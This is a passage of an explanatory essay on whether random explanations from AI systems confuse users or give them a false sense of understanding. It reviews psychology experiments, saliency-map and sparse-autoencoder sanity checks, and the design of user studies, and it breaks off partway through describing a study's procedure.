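# Do random explanations confuse users of AI systems, or leave them feeling that they understand?

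## The question and the psychology behind it

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that tries to make how AI systems work clear to the people who use them. It usually produces explanations that accompany a decision, such as a list of factors, a highlighted image or a paragraph of reasons. European law adds some pressure to do this. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a study of how explanations shape users' picture of an AI system, points out that Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Much of this effort is meant for end users, who use an AI system or are affected by its output but did not build it. One way to find out whether an explanation helps them is to replace it with a random one and see what changes.

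Suppose a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan. To explain the refusal, the software picks three of the twenty fields on the application form at random, regardless of what the system computed. The applicant receives a letter listing time in current job, number of credit cards, and years at present address as the reasons. She may be confused, or she may feel that she now knows why the bank turned her down.

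The confusion prediction is that a random explanation will lower a user's sense of understanding, because the factors it cites will not fit what she knows about her own case or sees the system do. The placebo prediction is that receiving reasons of any kind will raise her sense of understanding, much as real reasons would. An experiment with three groups can tell the predictions apart. If the confusion prediction is right, people who get a random explanation should rate their understanding lower than people who get a real one, and perhaps lower than people who get none. If the placebo prediction is right, the random and real groups should give about the same ratings, and the group with no explanation should give lower ones. Both effects could also occur at once, with the form of the explanation raising ratings and the misfit lowering them, which would leave a small net difference that is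 hard to interpret.

To be confused by a random explanation, the applicant has to have her own expectation about what matters to the bank, compare the letter with it, and blame the letter for any mismatch rather than the bank's system or her own ignorance. A mismatch is hard to spot in a single letter. If the system really relied on three of the twenty fields, a random draw of three would include at least one of them about 40% of the time, and most fields on a loan form look relevant to a loan anyway. A loan officer who reads fifty such letters a day is more likely to notice a problem, because she can see two near-identical applications with quite different reasons attached. The confusion prediction is therefore more credible for people who see many explanations than for people who see one.

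### Terms

A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal. Many explanations that end users see are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the model has given its output. A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe how the model reached its output, even when the output is correct. One common form is the feature attribution, a score for each part of the input that is meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. A saliency map shows these scores as highlights over an image or a curve.

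*The Illusion of Competence* follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in distinguishing faithful explanations from plausible ones. A faithful explanation accurately reflects what drove the model's output; some papers call such explanations "correct" or "high-fidelity". A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The bank's random letter would be faithful only by luck, but it may still be plausible.

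Understanding also needs to be divided into two kinds. Perceived understanding is how well users say they understand the system, usually on a rating scale. Demonstrated understanding is how well they do on a test of that understanding, such as forward simulation, in which they predict the model's output for a new input. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding. The confusion and placebo predictions are both about perceived understanding. There is less dispute about demonstrated understanding, because a random explanation contains no information about how the model decided and so can't help users predict its next decision.

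Researchers have also tested several different kinds of bad explanation, and the differences matter when reading their results.

| Kind of explanation | What the refused applicant reads | What she could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The three fields that did most to lower her score | Nothing wrong, though the factors may surprise her |
| Random | Three fields that the software drew by lot | Factors that do not fit her case, or that differ between similar applications |
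| Placebic | "We refused the loan because the algorithm's result was negative" | That the sentence has told her nothing |
| Misleading | "Your income was too low", when the model relied on her postcode | A false statement, if she has some other source of knowledge |

Researchers often cite studies of one kind of explanation as evidence about another. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information, so it cannot contradict what the user sees. Users' acceptance of placebic explanations therefore doesn't show whether random content would confuse them. A misleading explanation makes false claims about the model or the task, but those claims can be consistent from case to case. Users may accept it because of that consistency, which random explanations do not maintain for long.

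### An empty reason at the copier

The word "placebic" and much of the placebo prediction come from an experiment that did not involve computers. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether people attend to the content of what others tell them or only to its familiar form. An experimenter sat within sight of the copying machine in a library at the City University of New York. When someone put material on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter walked up and asked to go first with either 5 or 20 pages. The request included no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The 120 people approached did not know they were in a study, and the only measure was whether they agreed.

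If people weigh the information in a request, the empty reason should work no better than no reason, since everybody at a copier has to make copies. If they follow a script in which they consent to a favour when given any reason, the empty reason should work as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues expected people to follow the script for small favours and weigh the information for large ones. They counted a favour as small when the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter.

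| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones, where even the real reason's advantage was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

People tend to remember only the top row. Daniel Kahneman, in the *American Economic Review*, described the experiment as showing that people accept almost anything with the general form of an explanation, although 19 of the 25 people who heard the empty reason with a large request refused. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (Gelman, 2024) collects several similar retellings and reworks the numbers. With small and large favours pooled, agreement was 37.5% with no reason,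 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, which is compatible with no effect. For small favours alone, it raised agreement by 33 points, from 9 people out of 15 to 14 out of 15, with a standard error of 14. The difference in this effect between small and large favours is also uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

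Gelman also objects that a small, noisy data set offers many comparisons from which to pick a significant one. This objection is a little harsh, since the original paper presents the pattern as a prediction and the comparisons as planned. Still, the sample is very small given how much later writers have relied on it. Another weakness is that the size of the favour depended partly on how many pages the other person had brought, so the people in the top row had a lot of copying to do and may have differed from the others in more than the request they heard.

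Replications have not settled the matter. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the content. The second and third failed to reproduce the 1978 result, though their conditions and wording were not exactly the same. Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, reproduced the original pattern of compliance but argued that compliance is a poor measure of mindlessness. They also found signs of attention in situations that should have discouraged it.

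In *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with text messages. They sent daily reminders to 280 young people who had agreed to wear a motion sensor, and only some of the reminders gave a reason. According to a summary by the consultancy Irrational Labs, giving a reason made no reliable difference to how long people wore the sensor. One of the reasons began "Because your participation is precious", which is closer to flattery than to an empty reason, so the trial is more relevant to the effect of the word "because" than to the effect of placebic content.

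The copier experiment suggests only that an empty explanation from an AI system may get the same response as a real one when little is at stake and the user has no reason to stop and think. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, used the small-favour condition as their model when they adapted the design to a nutrition app. A loan refusal is more like the large favour, for which the 1978 figures, taken at face value, count against the placebo prediction. The experiment also did not test understanding. Langer and colleagues recorded whether people gave way to a stranger, which a person can do out of politeness while recognising that the reason is empty. There was no random condition either, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether ill-fitting content confuses people.

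Research on neuroscience jargon comes closer to measuring perceived understanding, because participants judged explanations directly. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* describes an experiment in which non-experts rated explanations of psychological phenomena, some of which included neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. The added neuroscience raised the ratings, especially for bad explanations. Experts thought it made the good ones worse. The irrelevant content improved non-experts' opinion of an explanation, as the placebo prediction requires, but it was technical and sounded relevant. Three random fields from a loan form may or may not sound relevant.

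### The illusion of explanatory depth

Users can also overrate their understanding before they see any explanation. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) showed this with everyday objects, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal account. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

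People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts and film plots, and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta, so it is not just a general habit of overrating oneself.

The drop was modest in a later study with the same basic procedure. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, asked 99 people about either devices or mental disorders, and the average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.03 on the seven-point scale, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation. In their second experiment, 50 people explained how mental disorders develop, and their ratings fell from 2.98 to 2.31. Another 50 listed as many characteristics of the disorders as they could, and their ratings hardly changed (2.97 before, 3.02 after).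 Thinking about the subject was not enough to lower people's confidence unless they also tried to explain it.

Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people asked how well they "understand" a zipper think first of what it does, and realize the question is about the mechanism only when they have to explain it. When the researchers told participants from the start to rate how well they understood the physical mechanism, the illusion shrank for the zipper and disappeared for a manual air pump. The same ambiguity affects any survey that asks users whether they understand an AI system. A loan applicant who strongly agrees that she understands the system may mean only that she knows it decides on loans and refused hers.

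*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) further complicates the usual account. In three preregistered experiments, people who had tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, also lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they had not explained, such as how snow forms. Failing to explain something seems to make people humbler in general, whether or not it shows them a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers and colleagues add that second ratings sometimes fall without any intervention, which is why two of their experiments included a group that explained nothing.

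The illusion of explanatory depth predicts that users of AI systems will rate their understanding higher than they can demonstrate, and that they will not find this out unless something makes them explain or predict. It does not predict that a random explanation will raise their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated their understanding at the first rating, before they had read any explanation. If users who saw random factors report a good understanding of the loan system, they might have reported the same with no explanation. Testing this requires a comparison group that sees no explanation.

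The illusion gives one reason for the placebo prediction. Zeveney and Marsh cite experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) in which people who had just searched the internet for explanations felt more able to explain other, unrelated things. They seemed to mistake knowledge they could look up for knowledge they already had. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the worry to answers from AI, which are even easier to obtain. An explanation on the screen might have the same effect whatever its content, though the search experiments did not test that.

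Some evidence from AI systems fits the pattern. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises work by Chromik and colleagues, who found that users who had seen explanations felt they understood a model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several ways of presenting a model, including feature importance scores and a plot of its decision boundaries. Participants found an explanation easiest to understand when they both grasped what it stated and did badly on questions about what it left out.

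## Checking whether an explanation depends on the model

The bank in the loan example chose its reasons at random. Few developers would do that on purpose, but a standard explanation method can also produce explanations that have little to do with the model. Some methods mostly reproduce the input, so the highlights on a photograph of a bird trace its outline whatever the model has learned. Others pick up noise, or search through so many candidate explanations that a few fit by chance. Language models can also write reasons that differ from what drove their answers, though detecting this requires other tests. Developers can and should check for most of these problems on a computer before they recruit users. If an explanation fails these checks, a user study can still measure how people react to it, but it cannot show that the explanation helped them understand the model.

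Looking at an explanation is a poor way to check whether it depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran photographs through an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model or training data. The results closely resembled the saliency maps from some well-known methods. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted under the label "bird" will easily take it for the model's reason for choosing that label.

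### The model randomisation test

A neural network computes its output in layers. Its weights, which are numbers that control how strongly one layer affects the next, hold what it learned in training. If random numbers replace them, the network has lost that learning, and an explanation of what it learned ought to change. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image, using the trained model.
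2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
3. Recompute the map for the same image and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

This took 17 rounds for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. A second version of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

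One of the similarity measures was Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For n pixels without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks.

Suppose an image has four pixels, which the original map ranks 4, 3, 2, 1. If the ranks after randomisation are 4, 3, 1, 2, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Randomisation has erased everything the network learned, yet the map has hardly changed, so the map barely depends on the model. If the new ranks are 2, 4, 1, 3, the squared differences add up to 10 and the correlation is 0, as it should be for a map that reflects what the model learned. A real test needs more than four pixels, since one in six random orderings of four pixels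 would give a correlation of 0.8 or higher.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly | Passed |
| GradCAM | How much the pixel's region supports the predicted class, judged from the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Like the gradient, but with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
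| Guided GradCAM | The two previous scores multiplied together | Failed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | A gradient, or a sum of gradients, multiplied by the pixel's own value or its difference from a blank image | Mixed |

The results were mixed because some comparisons kept the signs of the scores and others ignored them. These methods give a pixel a positive score if it counts for the predicted class and a negative score if it counts against. Suppose four pixels score +4, +3, −2, −1 before randomisation and +4, −3, +2, −1 after it. The rank correlation is 1 without the signs but 0.2 with them. On Inception v3, the signed correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the bird remained visible in the map through several more rounds. A map that shows only bright and dark areas leaves out the signs, so a user would see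 little change.

The bird stays visible because the gradient is multiplied by the input, so the pixel values carry the bird's shape into the map whatever the gradient is. Guided Backpropagation also seems to recover part of the input image, as Nie and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds. Adebayo and colleagues showed that the network's architecture can also be responsible, using a one-layer network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient is then the sum of the filter weights at the neighbouring positions where the result was positive. In a uniform patch, every position gives the same result, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge, the pattern of results changes and the scores change with it, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random.

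A companion test randomises the training data. The researchers shuffled the labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. For handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the shuffled labels had nothing to do with its shape. If the highlights on a CT scan looked the same after training on random diagnoses, they could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

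A map that fails these tests is not a random explanation, because its content comes from the image. It usually fits what the user can see, so she has little reason to be confused or to suspect that the map does not depend on the model.

### Objections to the test

A map might also stay the same because it is correct for both the trained and the untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the test images mostly show one centred object. A map for a trained network should highlight that object, and a map for an untrained one may do so too, since random networks already pick out some structure in images. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks had to differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation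 highlighted both halves for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one. It passed several such tasks, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but doubt that the test is demanding enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raised a problem that matters more for random explanations by showing mathematically that noise gets close to the best possible score on a common similarity measure. In the four-pixel example, a method that shuffled the ranks every time would average a correlation of 0. The bank's letter would also pass, because the three fields drawn after randomisation would be unrelated to the three drawn before. The test therefore catches explanations that copy the input but misses random ones. Running the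 method twice on the same model and the same case would reveal explanations drawn at random, but not gradient maps, which can look like noise but come out the same each time.

They also object to randomising from the top layer down, because this leaves the lower layers unchanged for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation, so we should expect some similarity. In networks with skip connections, which pass signals around a layer, randomising a single layer can leave even the outputs much the same.

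Binder and colleagues also compared the methods on an occlusion test, which covers the highest-scoring regions with a blurred copy of the image and measures how the model's output changes. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient there, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. This makes the randomisation test a bad basis for ranking methods, but it does not fully clear Guided Backpropagation, since a map that always marks the main object will do well on occlusion whenever the model relies on that object.

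Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes. The first averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap between methods then fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more disordered the map becomes once all the weights are random. No method was best across the networks and data sets they tried.

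### Where the test stands in 2025 and 2026

The test is still used as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which offers a reporting checklist, calls the two randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative in use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticisms and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic.

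Developers of new methods still have good reason to run this check. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can look like the output of an edge detector, so the paper compares them on 100 images before and after fully randomising the model. The regions selected in the two cases overlapped by only 4% of their combined area, and the correlation between the maps was 0.28, so the maps evidently depend on more than edges.

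Results from randomising a single layer are harder to interpret. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), randomising one of five layers left a Spearman correlation of 0.92, higher than the bad case in the four-pixel example. Three of the other layers gave about 0.1. The method may be insensitive to the first layer mentioned, or that layer may matter little for that image. Randomising the layers cumulatively from the top brought every correlation below 0.3.

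The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between its maps before and after full randomisation, a clear failure by that measure. But the rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of the image patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected from unrelated rankings. Smooth maps with similar values everywhere get a high cosine similarity even if their peaks are in different places. A tester should therefore randomise all the weights, report at least one measure based on ranks, and keep positive and negative signs if users will see them.

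### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The same kind of check applies to newer tools that describe a language model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce a larger model's internal activity through a wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers read the passages that activate each unit and give it a label, such as "terms related to measurements", hoping that the labels name concepts the model uses.

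Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia family of transformers (the type of network behind most language models), which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model then described 100 units from each autoencoder. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to tell which marked words really activated the unit.

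In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. Scores were near chance only in a control that replaced every word with fresh noise, so the descriptions did fit the units. But units in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words in both early and late layers, while later units in the trained network responded to a wider spread of words. A label such as "the word 'river'" can therefore describe a unit accurately without reflecting anything the model learned.

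Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the result has limits. Random networks scored lower than trained ones in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers and on chess had found clear differences between the two. They object to treating a high average score as proof that sparse autoencoders find something extra in trained models, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing extra.

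In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. These partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on the interpretability of their labels (0.87 against 0.90), on picking out known concepts with a single unit (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted edits to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

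These figures make the baselines look somewhat better than they are. The interpretability score comes from the mildest baseline, which starts from random directions but lets training turn each of them by up to 37 degrees. With the directions fixed completely, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62. With the activation patterns fixed at random, only about 30% of the units had an interpretability score above 0.7. So training does add something, but less than the usual scores suggest. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

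*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem is general. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper collects similar false findings that saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and other tools produced on random networks, and recommends also running every analysis on randomised versions of the model. Twenty randomised versions are enough for a basic significance test, because if the real model beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper calls this a low bar and adds that its framework does not cover what people understand.

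### Automatic scores and real users

Developers also score saliency maps without changing the model's weights. Localisation scores measure whether the highlights fall on the object that a human annotator marked. Deletion and insertion scores remove or restore pixels in order of importance and track the model's output. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) uses both kinds and warns that localisation penalises a faithful map if the classifier relies on the background, while deletion and insertion give the model images unlike any it has seen. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that such scores are sensitive to the size of the altered patches and what replaces them. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can score higher than leading methods.

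An early study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), tested whether such scores predict any benefit to people. In it, 320 lay users judged whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap or three similar images from the training data. One type of heatmap came from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

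| What users saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy, everyday images | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap (pixels that most raise the classifier's confidence) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Three localisation scores hardly predicted how well people did. The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM on everyday images. The correlations for the dog breeds and the other classifier-based heatmap were between −0.12 and 0.07. This part of the analysis covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. It did not include the randomisation test, so it cannot show whether passing that test helps users.

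The heatmap made without the classifier gives more direct evidence. GradCAM had passed the randomisation test in 2018, yet its users did no better than people whose heatmap was unrelated to the classifier. The test images included many that the classifier got wrong, some of them altered to fool it. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered everyday images to match their normal frequency, people with any of the three heatmaps were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone, compared with 4 points for people who saw only the label and confidence. A heatmap that draws attention to a bird can help someone judge whether "bird" is the right label, even if the classifier did not use the bird.

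The classifier in that study is now old, and judging labels is a different task from understanding how the system produces them. Nguyen and colleagues did not ask participants how well they understood the classifier, so it is unknown whether the heatmap made without the classifier left people feeling as well informed as GradCAM did.

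## Designing a test that separates feeling from understanding

A study has to measure both how well people think they understand the system and how well they actually understand it. The first measure shows whether an explanation unrelated to the model leaves people feeling as well informed as a real one does, and the second shows whether they are right.

### The comparison groups

Suppose the bank tests its letters on four groups of people, who all see the same loan applications and decisions. The first group gets no explanations. The second gets a placebic explanation with each decision, the third a random one and the fourth a faithful one. The difference between two groups' average ratings or test scores then isolates a single effect.

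| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Placebic minus none | The effect of getting an explanation at all |
| Faithful minus placebic | The effect of accurate content |
| Random minus placebic | The effect of wrong content |

A study that compares faithful explanations only with no explanation cannot show that content matters. If people who read the faithful explanations give higher ratings, the cause may be the accurate factors in them, the courtesy of getting a reason, or just the extra text. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) calls this design common but flawed, and recommends placebic explanations as the baseline instead.

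The test still needs a no-explanation group, because placebic (empty) explanations may not raise ratings at all. People were not significantly more satisfied with them than with no explanation in that study, which taught chess tactics, or in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which taught people when to claim a US Social Security pension.

In the pension study, Shymanski and colleagues distinguish random explanations from placebic ones and consider the random ones generally unsuitable as a baseline. That is reasonable for measuring the value of good content, since a random explanation can mislead people as well as fail to inform them. But a test of whether end users notice wrong content has to include random explanations.

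The groups should differ only in the explanation, which is hard to arrange. In the chess study, most of the screen blurred for a moment whenever the program gave an explanation, so people without explanations could play faster and with fewer interruptions. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that annoyance at the interruptions hid some of the benefit they had expected. A placebic sentence is also usually shorter than a list of three factors, so it needs padding that adds no information. Random and faithful letters are easier to match, because both can list three fields in the same wording.

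The test also needs a rule for choosing the factors listed in the random letters. If they are drawn at random, some will be real factors in the decision. Excluding the real factors would avoid this, but the letters would then be reliably wrong instead of random. Another option is to give each person the faithful explanation for a different application. Those letters look realistic, but readers could still learn from them which fields the model uses most often.

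Each person should see only real or only random explanation letters, because seeing both invites a comparison that ordinary users never get to make. The number of letters per person should match real use, with one for a loan applicant and many for a loan officer.

### Questionnaires

The simplest measure of perceived understanding is a statement such as "I understand how the system decides", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People in all four groups must be able to rate it. The pension study included statements such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better", which made no sense to people who had seen no explanations, so two of its three ratings had no baseline.

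A better-known instrument is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5. One is that they understand from the explanation how the system works. The others are that the explanation is satisfying, is detailed enough, seems complete, tells them how to use the system, is useful to their goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust it. Researchers still use the scale, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, gave all its participants a slightly reworded version.

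Only the first statement directly measures perceived understanding, so a total score can rise just because a letter looks thorough. The evidence for the scale is also weak. Thirty-five people at a meeting of XAI researchers judged how essential each statement was. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The higher average exceeds 40, the maximum for eight five-point statements, so the raters must have used a different version of the scale.

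For testing random explanations, the scale's most serious weakness is that it has no statement for which agreement counts against the explanation. The draft had one, "contains irrelevant details", but many of the 35 judges found it confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. It was probably the statement most likely to detect a letter that lists arbitrary factors. Without it, someone who tends to agree with every statement will also get a high score.

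Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, add that people do not always want a complete explanation, although the scale asks whether they got one. They also criticise the single questions that researchers often write for one study without checking them thoroughly. Their own scales measure how transparent a technology seems to users. Hein and colleagues stress that finding out whether users understand it takes additional research, such as knowledge tests.

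Trust, satisfaction and perceived understanding don't always rise and fall together. An applicant who learns that the bank relied on her postcode may understand the system better and trust it less. A polite letter may satisfy her even if she doesn't think she understands anything new. So a study that finds equal trust in two kinds of explanation hasn't shown that they produce equal perceived understanding.

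Asking people to rate satisfaction, understandability and trust separately may not be enough to distinguish them. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare two explanations of why a system had judged a product review genuine or fake. One gave reasons in sentences and the other highlighted words in the review. The estimated correlation between satisfaction and understandability was 0.99, and between understandability and trust 0.97. People seem to have formed one overall impression and used it to answer almost every question. The side-by-side comparison may have made this worse, since people tend to rate a clear favourite higher on everything. Only mental effort correlated weakly with the other ratings (0.21 to 0.35).

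### Tests with right answers

Measuring demonstrated understanding requires questions with right answers. In forward simulation, the bank would show people new applications without the decisions and ask whether the system will approve or refuse each one. The right answer is the system's actual decision, even if that decision is a mistake.

People who have seen no explanation may still score above chance by using common sense, for example by assuming that a high income helps. The test should therefore include cases in which the system departs from common sense, such as a high earner refused because of her postcode. It should also leave out the explanations for the test cases, since one that begins "We refused" gives away the answer.

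In other tests, people find the errors in an explanation, draw a diagram of how the system works, or describe it in their own words. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because the results may conflict. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams were no better at predicting, and another in which people ran a simulated factory process well despite a limited or incorrect understanding of it. They also suggest asking people to rate their confidence in each prediction and give a reason for it.

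Some tests measure knowledge of the subject instead of the system. The chess study scored people on solving puzzles, and the pension study on choosing the best age to claim. The systems in both studies gave the right answers, so people who learned the subject also learned to predict the system. But at the bank, someone might become a good judge of credit risk and still be unable to predict a system that relies on postcodes.

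Ratings cannot replace tests of understanding. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people rated an explanation of how the algorithm works overall as more understandable than a feature attribution for a single decision. But the people who saw the feature attribution did better on the test.

### Confusion and attention

Researchers seldom ask about confusion directly. Shymanski and colleagues expected people who got no explanations in the pension study to be more confused, but none of their survey statements mentioned confusion. A low rating of understanding is a poor measure of it, because a person may give a low rating when a letter contradicts what she knows or when it is too short. A tester could add statements such as "Some of the reasons did not fit the case" and "The reasons made me less sure how the system works". Everyone who gets any kind of explanation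 can answer these.

People can't be confused by an explanation they don't read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) recorded how long people spent on explanations. Their analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Some participants also saw an explanation containing a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of them missed it.

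That check was hard to pass. Spillner and colleagues admit they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in an easy case where the system agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally spent only about half as long on suggestions they already agreed with. Still, if the bank's random and faithful letters get equal ratings, reading times would help show whether people accepted the random reasons or skipped them.

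Reading time is hard to interpret by itself, because people may linger over a text when they are confused or when they are interested. Reading time also depends on format. In the same study, a written explanation roughly quadrupled the time before the final choice compared with no explanation. It is more useful to compare random and faithful explanations of the same length and to have participants rate their mental effort.

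### The order of the questions

Testing people can change how well they think they understand. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) measured this change by adapting Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to an AI system. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform, where a model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It used seven facts about each borrower.

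The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method for computing feature attributions. SHAP starts from a base value, which was a 32% risk in this study, and gives each fact a Shapley value, the number of percentage points by which that fact raised or lowered the prediction. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 points. The base value and all the Shapley values add up to the model's prediction.

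A fact's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the prediction when facts are revealed to the model one at a time, taken over every possible order. In an invented case, a model predicts a borrower's risk from income and postcode. The predicted risk is 30% given neither fact, 40% given only income, 50% given only postcode, and 80% given both. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. Postcode adds 20 or 40 points, so its value is 30. The two values account for the whole 50-point rise, but they don't show that the facts together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Someone who sees such values for a few borrowers may wrongly think she can work out the model's predictions for others.

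Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107 crowd workers did the study online by themselves. The procedure had five steps:

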